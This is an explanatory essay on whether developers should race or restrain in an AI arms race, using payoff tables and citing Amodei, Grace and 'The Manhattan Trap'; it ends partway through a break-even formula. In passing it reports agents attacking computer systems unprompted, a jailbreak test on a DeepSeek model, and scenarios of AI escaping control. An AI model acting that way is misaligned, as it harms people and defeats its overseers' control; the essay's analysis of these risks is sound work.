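# Cooperation or defection in an AI arms race: the case for unilateral restraint and the case against it

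## The choice and the games used to describe it

In an AI arms race, companies or states develop advanced artificial intelligence as fast as they can, each trying to be first or to avoid being second. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, lead this development, and both governments treat progress in AI as a matter of national strength. Many participants consider the race dangerous. They worry about misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, and about loss of control, where AI systems act against human interests and nobody can correct them. Loss of control would harm both the developer and its rival.

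Suppose a developer or government believes all this and expects its rival to continue regardless. Should it stop? Developers commonly answer that stopping alone would be useless or worse. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026, but he also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

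### What restraint means, and between whom

Restraint here means deliberately developing AI more slowly than one could, or stopping, for the sake of safety. It is unilateral if it does not depend on the rival doing the same, and conditional if it holds only while the rival also restrains itself. A company that promises to pause once its competitors pause is offering conditional restraint, and it continues development as before until they accept. Under Amodei's plan, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic would unilaterally give outside evaluators employee-level access, while limits on progress itself would come through coordination with other companies and governments. A side can also combine the two kinds of restraint by pausing first, without any promise from the rival, and resuming if the rival fails to follow.

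Slowing also differs from stopping. Fudenberg and Koh represent a firm's speed as a number from zero (a pause) to one (a race at full speed). Pacing is an intermediate speed at which capabilities grow no faster than safety work can keep up with. A side that slows gives up less of its lead than a side that stops, so an argument against a unilateral stop may not apply to a modest unilateral delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause also does not end the danger at once, because systems that have already outpaced the available safety measures remain hazardous until those measures catch up.

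*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. An American company that pauses loses revenue, staff and influence, first to other American companies. If the United States pauses, it loses ground to China, and the stakes include military power. A government can also bind all the companies in its country by law, but no comparable authority can bind both the United States and China. An argument that works for one race therefore has to be reassessed for the other.

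### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces a situation like this to a payoff table. Two players, A and B, each choose between two moves without knowing the other's choice, so there are four possible outcomes. Each player ranks the outcomes, and numbers called payoffs record the ranking, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In the table below, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

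| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the AI case, a side gets 5 if it gains a commanding lead over a rival that held back. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and progress is slower and safer. Each gets 1 if both race, which is hurried and dangerous but leaves neither behind. A side that holds back alone gets 0, because it is exposed to its rival's power and accidents.

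If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. Mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only its own move. A side that switched to restraint would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing.

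This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at RAND in 1950. The name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that people who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could stand in for human thinking at most tasks) assume this structure, but they dispute that it fits. They also stress that only the order of the payoffs matters here, so racing would still dominate if the 5 were replaced with 500.

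Strategists reasoned this way long before the game had a name. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a defensive advantage by building if Russia stayed inactive, and would be much worse off without a railway of its own if Russia built. So Britain should build. Jervis notes that the memorandum left out the fourth outcome, in which neither side builds, and that this strongly biased the analysis. Including that outcome would not have changed which move was dominant, but it would have shown what both sides stood to lose by building.

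### The stag hunt

Now exchange the 5 and the 3, so that each side likes mutual restraint better than racing ahead of a rival that held back.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This order of preference makes sense for a side that expects little good from winning, for instance because a hurried victory would probably end in loss of control. The game is now a stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Racing no longer dominates, because A does best by matching the other side, restraining if it restrains (5 against 3) and racing if it races (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, since neither side gains by changing course alone.

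A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B restrains. Restraint then brings A an average of 5*q*, and racing brings 3*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + 2*q*. Restraint has the higher average payoff when *q* is greater than one-third, so it can be the better choice even if A thinks B is somewhat more likely to race than to restrain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoffs are 3*q* for restraint and 1 + 4*q* for racing, so racing is better whatever the value of *q*. Its advantage grows as *q* rises, because A gains more by racing when B restrains than when B races.

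The one-third threshold depends on the particular payoffs used. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) gives the hunters 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare whatever the other does, and nothing for hunting stag alone. With those payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice only if a hunter thinks his partner is more than three-quarters likely to do the same. The order of the payoffs determines which game the players are in, but the trust they need depends on the size of the gaps between payoffs, which nobody has measured for AI. A developer also needs more trust in each competitor when there are more of them. If one racing company is enough to spoil restraint for everyone, a developer may race even when it thinks each competitor will probably hold back. For example, if it thinks each of four competitors is 70 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that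 all four do so is about 24 per cent, which is below the one-third it needs.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that competition between the United States and China resembles a stag hunt, since both countries would gain by preventing dangerous mistakes and by developing AI commercially for mutual benefit. Those gains are plausible, but they do not show that the game is a stag hunt, because both sides also gain from cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (each gets 3 instead of 1). In a stag hunt, each government must also prefer shared restraint to winning alone, which is a much stronger claim about what leaders in Washington and Beijing want.

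### When a mutual race is the worst outcome

For someone who is certain that the rival will race, only the right-hand column of each table matters. In that column, racing brings 1 and restraint brings 0 in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt supports restraint on the condition that the rival also holds back, or as a gamble that it will have the good sense to do so, but it gives no self-interested reason to stop alone when the rival is certain to continue.

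That changes if restraining alone is better than a mutual race, perhaps because two hurried developers are much more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. Exchanging the 1 and the 0 in the prisoner's dilemma turns it into chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. The same exchange turns the stag hunt into harmony, in which restraint is the dominant strategy.

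| Game | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Restrain | Race |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Race | Restrain |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Restrain | Restrain |

Chicken is an awkward game for advocates of restraint, because a side that expects its rival to race should hold back, and a rival that knows this has a strong reason to race. Jervis describes how each player therefore tries to convince the other that it will stand firm and that only the other can prevent disaster by backing down.

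The two players may also rank the outcomes differently. Formal models of AI races, including *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), derive these rankings from estimates of danger, advantage and lead. In some of the cases they model, the leading country pauses unilaterally.

The players' behavior alone does not show which game they are in. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that an observer of conflict should first suspect deadlock, in which at least one side prefers mutual conflict to mutual cooperation. Two sides racing at full speed could be in a prisoner's dilemma, in a stag hunt with too little trust, or in a deadlock, where "we would stop if they did" is untrue for at least one side.

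### Playing more than once

All of this assumes that each side chooses once. Repetition can turn one game into another, as Skyrms shows with a short calculation that also works for the first table above. Suppose that after every round there is a 60 per cent chance of another, which makes two and a half rounds on average. Each side either races in every round or is watchful, restraining until the other races and then racing for good. Two watchful sides get 3 each per round, or 7.5 each in all. A constant racer facing a watchful opponent gets 5 once and then 1 per round, an average total of 6.5, while its opponent gets 1.5. Two constant racers get 2.5 each. Each side's best outcome is now shared restraint, and its second best is exploiting the other, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which the remaining difficulty is trust. With these payoffs, being watchful is the better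 choice if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be watchful too.

Whether AI development resembles this is disputed. Each new generation of models might count as a round, after which each side looks at what the other has done. Jervis similarly argues that in diplomacy, when states break a large transaction into small ones, a single betrayal does little harm and the other side sees it in time. But Abraham and colleagues object that the standard repeated game leaves out a critical feature of the race, which is that artificial general intelligence arrives only once and ends the game. If both sides know which round is the last, each will race in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

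### The security dilemma

An arms race can begin even when no state wants to win it. Jervis uses the term "security dilemma" for situations in which the measures a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Some protective measures, such as bars on a house's windows, threaten nobody. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that strong could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever British ministers intended. Germany built its own fleet, which Britain saw as an offensive weapon.

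In a stag hunt, this process can lower *q*, each side's estimate of the chance that the other will restrain itself. One side speeds up from fear, and the other reads the acceleration as ambition and lowers its estimate. Both estimates may end up below the threshold at which restraint is the better choice. Jervis adds that leaders who assume everyone knows their intentions are peaceful will take any objection as proof of hostility. He also saw danger in the opposite error of mistaking ambition for fear. British governments in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, and conciliation failed disastrously.

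Jervis argues that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition looks hard to meet for AI, since the same general-purpose system can serve a hospital, a bank or an army. The dilemma also eases when a state can survive being exploited, because it can then wait to see what the other does. Americans debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed partly about whether their country could survive a Soviet lead. Opponents of a crash programme thought its margin of safety was wide enough, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union built the bomb first.

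### Where the four positions part

People who think a side should race when its rival will not stop rely on the right-hand column of the prisoner's dilemma, where holding back alone is the worst result. Those who recommend restraint out of self-interest reply that this is the wrong table, because a mutual race is worse still. Others would restrain first to draw the rival along, and they deny that the two sides choose only once and without seeing each other's choice. Some hold that restraint is owed to the people a race endangers, and they disagree with the others partly about what payoffs can decide. Payoffs can include concern for others. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that firms that also weighed society's losses would find it easier to keep to a safe pace. But a person who believes restraint is a duty may accept every figure in the first table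 and still deny that raising a payoff from 0 to 1 gives anyone the right to put the rest of humanity at risk.

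## The case for racing when rivals will not stop

Many people who want their side to race accept that the race is dangerous. In their view, a side that stops alone gives up its influence over the outcome and leaves the danger where it was. Call the side that has to decide A and its rival B, as in the tables above. The argument then has four premises:

1. B will continue whatever A does.
2. Whoever comes first gains a decisive advantage, large enough to impose its will on others, or at least a lasting one.
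3. B's victory would be worse than A's.
4. If A stops, the danger remains, and B creates it instead.

A small calculation shows how the four premises combine. Suppose that A's victory is worth 1, B's victory 0.4 and a catastrophe that ruins both 0. Suppose also that A has an even chance of coming first if it races, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent whether A races or not. Racing is then worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.56, and stopping is worth 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. Racing is still better if the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent, though the values fall to 0.07 and 0.04. Someone who accepts all four premises can therefore expect AI to end in disaster and race anyway. This result depends heavily on the assumption that A's choice does not affect the chance of catastrophe. If A's entry raised that chance from 20 to 60 per cent, racing would be worth 0.28, less than the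 0.32 for stopping.

The four premises support racing only against a rival that is also racing. They give A no reason to reject a deal under which both sides stop, and people who accept all four premises disagree about whether to seek such a deal.

### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and compress a decade of progress into a year or less, so that a lead of months could decide a war. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. He thought China could still compete, partly by stealing American work, and that any arms control treaty would be unstable because either side could break out of it too quickly.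 He wanted the United States to build a comfortable lead and give up some of it for safety if necessary.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei applied the argument to companies and to states. He wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt. He did not withdraw this argument when he called for a slower pace in September. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and that a broad deal to limit the pace of AI would be very hard to reach because the incentive to defect could be enormous. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still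 called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

President Trump rejected even the slower pace. The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", as AP reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. To protect that lead, Trump had already called off the signing of an executive order on AI in May, according to The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* (2026). However, an analyst quoted there thought a light review process would hardly slow the leading American companies.

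Trump also denies much of the danger, so unlike Amodei he does not need to argue that stopping would leave it in place. He called the warnings a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. He told any company frightened by its own unreleased models to slow down, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for racing, because it recommends unilateral restraint to a single company. Amodei says such a company would be overtaken almost at once.

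Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win at AI either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open models (free for anyone to download and modify) on which everyone else builds. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, and that China already leads in open models. But popular open models bring a country customers and influence, which are worth much less than the decisive advantage that superintelligence could bring. The phrase "winning AI" covers both outcomes, but the case for accepting a risk of catastrophe depends on a decisive advantage being at stake.

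### Racing for relative power

A rival's victory can be worse for A simply because A lost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express this in a formula for the security of each side:

*U* = *m*(own) − *ψ* × *m*(rival)

Here *m* is the capability of a side's AI, and *ψ* (psi) is a positive number that sets how much the rival's capability counts against that side. Suppose both sides start at 10, and racing adds 4 to a side's capability. A's score is then as follows.

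| | *ψ* = 0.5 | *ψ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A races alone | 9 | −1 |
| Both pause | 5 | −5 |
| Both race | 7 | −7 |
| A pauses alone | 3 | −11 |

Racing adds 4 to A's score whatever B does, so it is dominant for every value of *ψ*. If A pauses alone, it also ends up worse off than it began, since both sides started with a score of 5 or −5. Catalini and colleagues add that if safety work slows the growth of capability, both sides will do as little of that work as they can get by with.

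They call this a prisoner's dilemma, but the formula produces one only if *ψ* is above 1, meaning that a side minds its rival's gains more than it values equal gains of its own. When *ψ* is 0.5, each side prefers a mutual race (7) to a mutual pause (5), a deadlock in which neither would want a treaty. The formula also leaves out the danger of AI, which would make a mutual race worse for both. Catalini and colleagues assume that states treat defeat as an immediate threat and loss of control as a later one. That may describe governments well, but it does not show that they choose wisely, since a side that counts only relative power will neglect safety however great the danger.

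A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but race because each fears the other's victory more. Only the winner gets the prize, though both share the risk of extinction. In the earlier calculation, this means scoring B's victory at or near 0, the same as a catastrophe. Stopping is then worth almost nothing, so racing is better at nearly any level of danger. Much therefore depends on whether defeat really is about as bad as extinction. The citizens of a defeated country would still be alive and might one day recover what they had lost.

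### Letting the more careful side lead

A may also think that B's victory would be worse for everyone, because B would develop AI less carefully. A has this reason to race only if it is in fact the more careful side and will use its lead to be careful.

Amodei wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. That would give the democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build AI with more attention to its risks and still finish comfortably ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he said that if the two countries were level, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts the achievable lead at 12 to 24 months, given tighter export controls and an end to distillation, in which Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic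 expects that without such a lead, companies would release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to adopt safety rules for fear of falling behind.

If B's speed does not depend on A's, and A is 12 months ahead, A can stop for 12 months or work at half speed for two years before B catches up. This version of the argument therefore allows some unilateral restraint, up to the length of the lead. It also does not strictly require A to hurry, because A can widen its lead by slowing B down.

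The leader may not be willing to use such a lead to take extra care. A side that cares only about relative power never will, because each month it gives up reduces that power. A more public-spirited leader still faces two difficulties. It cannot know exactly how far ahead it is, so it will want to keep some of its lead in reserve. And extra care is most valuable just before AI can do most AI research by itself, which is also when each month of lead matters most if coming first is decisive.

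There is little evidence so far that leaders will give up part of a lead for safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he would rather not leave the pace of AI to its chief executive. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American companies in effect asked to give up some of the national lead, and the president replied that he wanted to keep it. Defenders of the strategy can fairly answer that a side must have a lead before it can give any of it up, but a lead is then useful for safety only if someone with the authority to give it up is willing to do so.

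### Whether coming first is decisive

Amodei imagines one state controlling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI systems more capable than any human expert. Other states could not defend themselves against its drones, cyberattacks and propaganda without comparable AI. Because each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leader might also pull further ahead. Nuclear weapons might not deter such a state, because its AI might find an opponent's submarines, manipulate the people who operate the opponent's weapons or disable the satellites that detect a launch. The state might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would be justified. Amodei is not certain that any of this is possible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

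In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds this argument more asserted than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should count for so little. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* similarly predicts that as advanced models become widely available, success will depend on who uses them best. Anthropic itself concedes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. If there is no finish line, a country that falls into second place can recover.

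Bauschard also asks why anyone should expect the United States to remain in control of an AI powerful enough to make all those other strengths irrelevant. This is a problem for the case for racing, which depends on AI being strong enough to defeat a great power yet still obedient to its owner. Such AI is possible, but the leader in the race would have to recognise when it had built it, and then refrain from building anything stronger.

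Recent progress has made a runaway lead more plausible. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He gave this as his first reason for slowing down, since such progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. AI's role in building its successors therefore makes a lead more valuable, but it also makes rushing to get one more dangerous.

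### Whose victory would be worse

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state, and has already used AI to repress the Uyghurs. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but powerful AI would remove that limit.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that this is the wrong test because other countries should worry about whether a government is aggressive. Whether it is authoritarian concerns its own citizens first, as Amodei concedes. Amodei answers that AI could let a repressive state extend its rule abroad, and that even without conquest, several autocracies might each hold their own populations down indefinitely. An American lead could prevent the second outcome only if the United States used it against those governments, and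 Amodei does want a democratic coalition to "contain them". He also worries about democracies that are competing in AI, ranking them second on his list of threats because AI could help a government evade the safeguards that protect its own citizens.

Some evidence supports the claim that American developers are more careful. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers at a US government centre used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These differences in disclosure and in refusing harmful requests are large, but they do not show that any company can keep control of a far more capable system. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's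 agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and he says that similar but less severe incidents occurred at other companies, including his own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Chinese developers can be just as sure that they are the safer side. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates a widely read September 2026 post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority, and says he works at DeepSeek because it gives its models away. He writes that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as grave as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that readers in China's technology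 forums overwhelmingly supported the post. DeepSeek and Anthropic cannot both be the more careful developer, and a developer's confidence that it is the careful one is poor evidence, because a careless developer could feel just as confident.

### Whether stopping only changes who creates the danger

If one of several companies at a similar level stops, the others will probably reach the same point soon afterwards. This claim is weaker when a whole country stops. Kumari cites a White House estimate that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's computing power, so the rest of the world could hardly replace its work immediately. And if Chinese laboratories keep up partly by copying American models, as Anthropic says, they would have less to copy once the Americans stopped. Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field. In each case, A's decision affects when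 the danger arrives as well as who creates it.

An advocate of racing can reply that a delay has little value if a less careful developer still builds the technology eventually. The value of a delay depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk if leading developers spend it making AI safe, with the leading models available to study. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones.

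### The same argument in Beijing

Amodei says he cannot see how anyone could persuade authoritarian states to stop. Chinese commentators say much the same about American companies. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, the industry analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no company will slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. The trade researcher Zhou Mi adds that Americans assume other countries would treat them as they would treat others. Liu reasons similarly about his own work, writing that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still develop.

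A Chinese official could make the whole case for racing from American statements. The president says that the United States will not slow down and that whoever wins AI wins. Amodei wants democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he raises the possibility that people should no longer accept autocracy as a form of government. To Beijing, an American victory then looks like a threat to the state's survival, and Chinese restraint looks like a way to bring that victory about. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "certain countries" of restricting others' access to technology in the name of national security.

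The premise that B will continue whatever A does may therefore be partly self-fulfilling, since A's reasons for racing give B reasons to race too. Still, China might continue even if the United States stopped. Chinese officials who complain of containment have an interest in getting American export controls lifted, and China has economic and political motives for developing AI that do not depend on American rhetoric. ChinaTalk judges that Beijing will not give up a useful technology because another country fears hypothetical dangers. American advocates of racing may therefore be right that China would continue for now, but wrong to assume that they cannot influence what it does later.

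## The case that restraint serves whoever restrains

Some writers think that winning an AI race may destroy the winner. Like advocates of racing, who expect the winner to benefit, they consider only the interests of the side making the choice. If they are right, racing can be a mistake even for a player who cares about nobody else.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has made this argument for several years. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she wrote that one party to a conventional arms race can in theory pull ahead and win, whereas the winner of a race to advanced AI may be the AI itself. People often object that companies and governments plainly are racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she replies that they can be racing without standing to win anything by it, like chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for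 checkers.

Grace's main comparison is with Troy. Several cities are hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get one first. None of them knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Grace asks whether seeing other cities do this is reason enough to want the biggest horse in your own town square. She thinks the difference between racing and having good reason to race matters because people use the race to excuse imposing great risks on others in order to win. They also use it to excuse giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, assuming that the rivals' incentives leave them no choice. Neither excuse holds if going faster doesn't benefit the racer.

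The Trojan horse comparison makes restraint look safer than it is. A city that kept its gates shut might be spared when soldiers hidden in a horse sacked its neighbour, but an AI system that escaped control in one country could harm every other. A side that refuses to build such a system still faces the danger from everyone else's, so it has to ask how much danger its own would add.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, contrasts this shared danger with the danger from older weapons. A missile mainly harms the adversary, and its developer has to fear only the adversary's response. Uncontrolled superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, threatens both the developer and the rival. The Manhattan Project scientists who built the first atomic bomb also understood how it worked. A superintelligence could work as well as its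 builders hoped and still pursue aims they never intended.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Suppose the present situation, in which nobody has built superintelligence, is worth 0 to A, victory is worth *W*, and catastrophe is worth −*D*. Let *p* be the chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe. If B restrains, racing brings A an average of (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. This is less than 0 when *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), so A then does better to restrain as well. The threshold is 50 per cent if A thinks catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10 per cent if catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

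Above the threshold, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The formula does not include the harm A would suffer if B won, because B is holding back. So if A can trust B to hold back, fear of losing is no reason to race.

But this calculation applies only if B restrains. If B races, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, A faces much the same danger whether or not it races, and racing gives it a chance of winning. A therefore does better to race, just as a player in a stag hunt does better to defect when the other player defects.

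*Against racing to AGI* reaches the stag hunt in more steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing and change one payoff at a time.

| Payoff to one side | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
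| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Advocates of restraint assign a lower value to a mutual race because they see several largely independent ways for it to end in catastrophe. AI might seize power, its owners might misuse it, or a frightened rival might start a war to stop the other side's development. Society might also break down under one disruption after another, or people might hand over control little by little. Research on making AI do what its developers intend directly addresses only the first of these. Racing also weakens that research, because if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next arrives. Even a test that reveals danger is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

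The second change lowers the value of racing alone. A decisive advantage may require a lead of many steps, and rivals can shorten a lead by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races.

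Only the last change makes restraint the better choice when the other side restrains, and it gives the same payoffs as the stag hunt at the start. It depends on benefits that the two sides obtain together, such as agreed safety rules and joint research, so a side that stops alone cannot count on them. In all four rows, a side gets 0 if it restrains alone and at least 1 if both sides race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a side should race when it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think no one is ever in that position. They add in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination. That could make a mutual race worse than restraining alone, and restraint would then be the best response even to a rival that races. But a rival racing alone could also cause extinction, so this argument works only if a second racer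 makes extinction considerably more likely.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these premises, which underlie proposals like the commission's, make the race disastrous for the states in it.

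The first reason for the leader to hold back is the risk of war. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The leader could avoid this only if the rival did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing. A project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. And if the rival expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

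The premises also imply a greater risk of losing control. Other states could keep up with steady improvement in AI, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden leap, which would leave the least time to develop methods of control. A system that could overpower foreign armies would also be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it power over their own country as well as others. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory achieved in haste and secrecy would probably end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

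In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly argue that a racing state may lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. They add that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Two governments could therefore judge the balance of power differently and go to war, each expecting to win.

Katzke and Futerman assign mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraining alone 0. With those numbers, restraint has the higher average payoff for a side that thinks its rival is more than one-ninth (about 11 per cent) likely to restrain. They infer that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still keep both sides in it. The inference is sound as long as mutual restraint really is that much better than a race.

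They do not claim that a state should hold back regardless of what its rival does, and one of their examples shows why. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. If the United States considers a Chinese victory no better than loss of control, building carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 per cent chance, so a state that cares only about its survival will build.

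The argument in Goldstein and Salib's *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) also depends on the rival's consent. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets 50 million dollars and the loser is shot in the head. It may make sense to race with a head start that leaves only half a mile to run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel. They conclude that America has reason to seek a truce now that China is catching up. But they accept that if the runners cannot cancel the race, each should run as fast as possible.

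Still, some of the dangers described in "The Manhattan Trap" fall on the state that races, so it can avoid them by stopping even if its rival never agrees to anything. A state that stays out of the race gives its rival no reason to bomb its data centres, and it doesn't build a system that its own officials could use to seize power. A government deciding whether to stop alone should count these avoided dangers as benefits.

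### A break-even point for stopping alone

Suppose B refuses every deal and races. A values catastrophe at 0, its own victory at *W* and a safe victory by B at *L*. Let *w* be A's chance of winning if it joins the race. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if both race, and *q* the chance if B races alone (not the *q* used for trust in the stag hunt).

Joining the race is worth (1 − *p*) × (*wW* + (1 − *w*)*L*).

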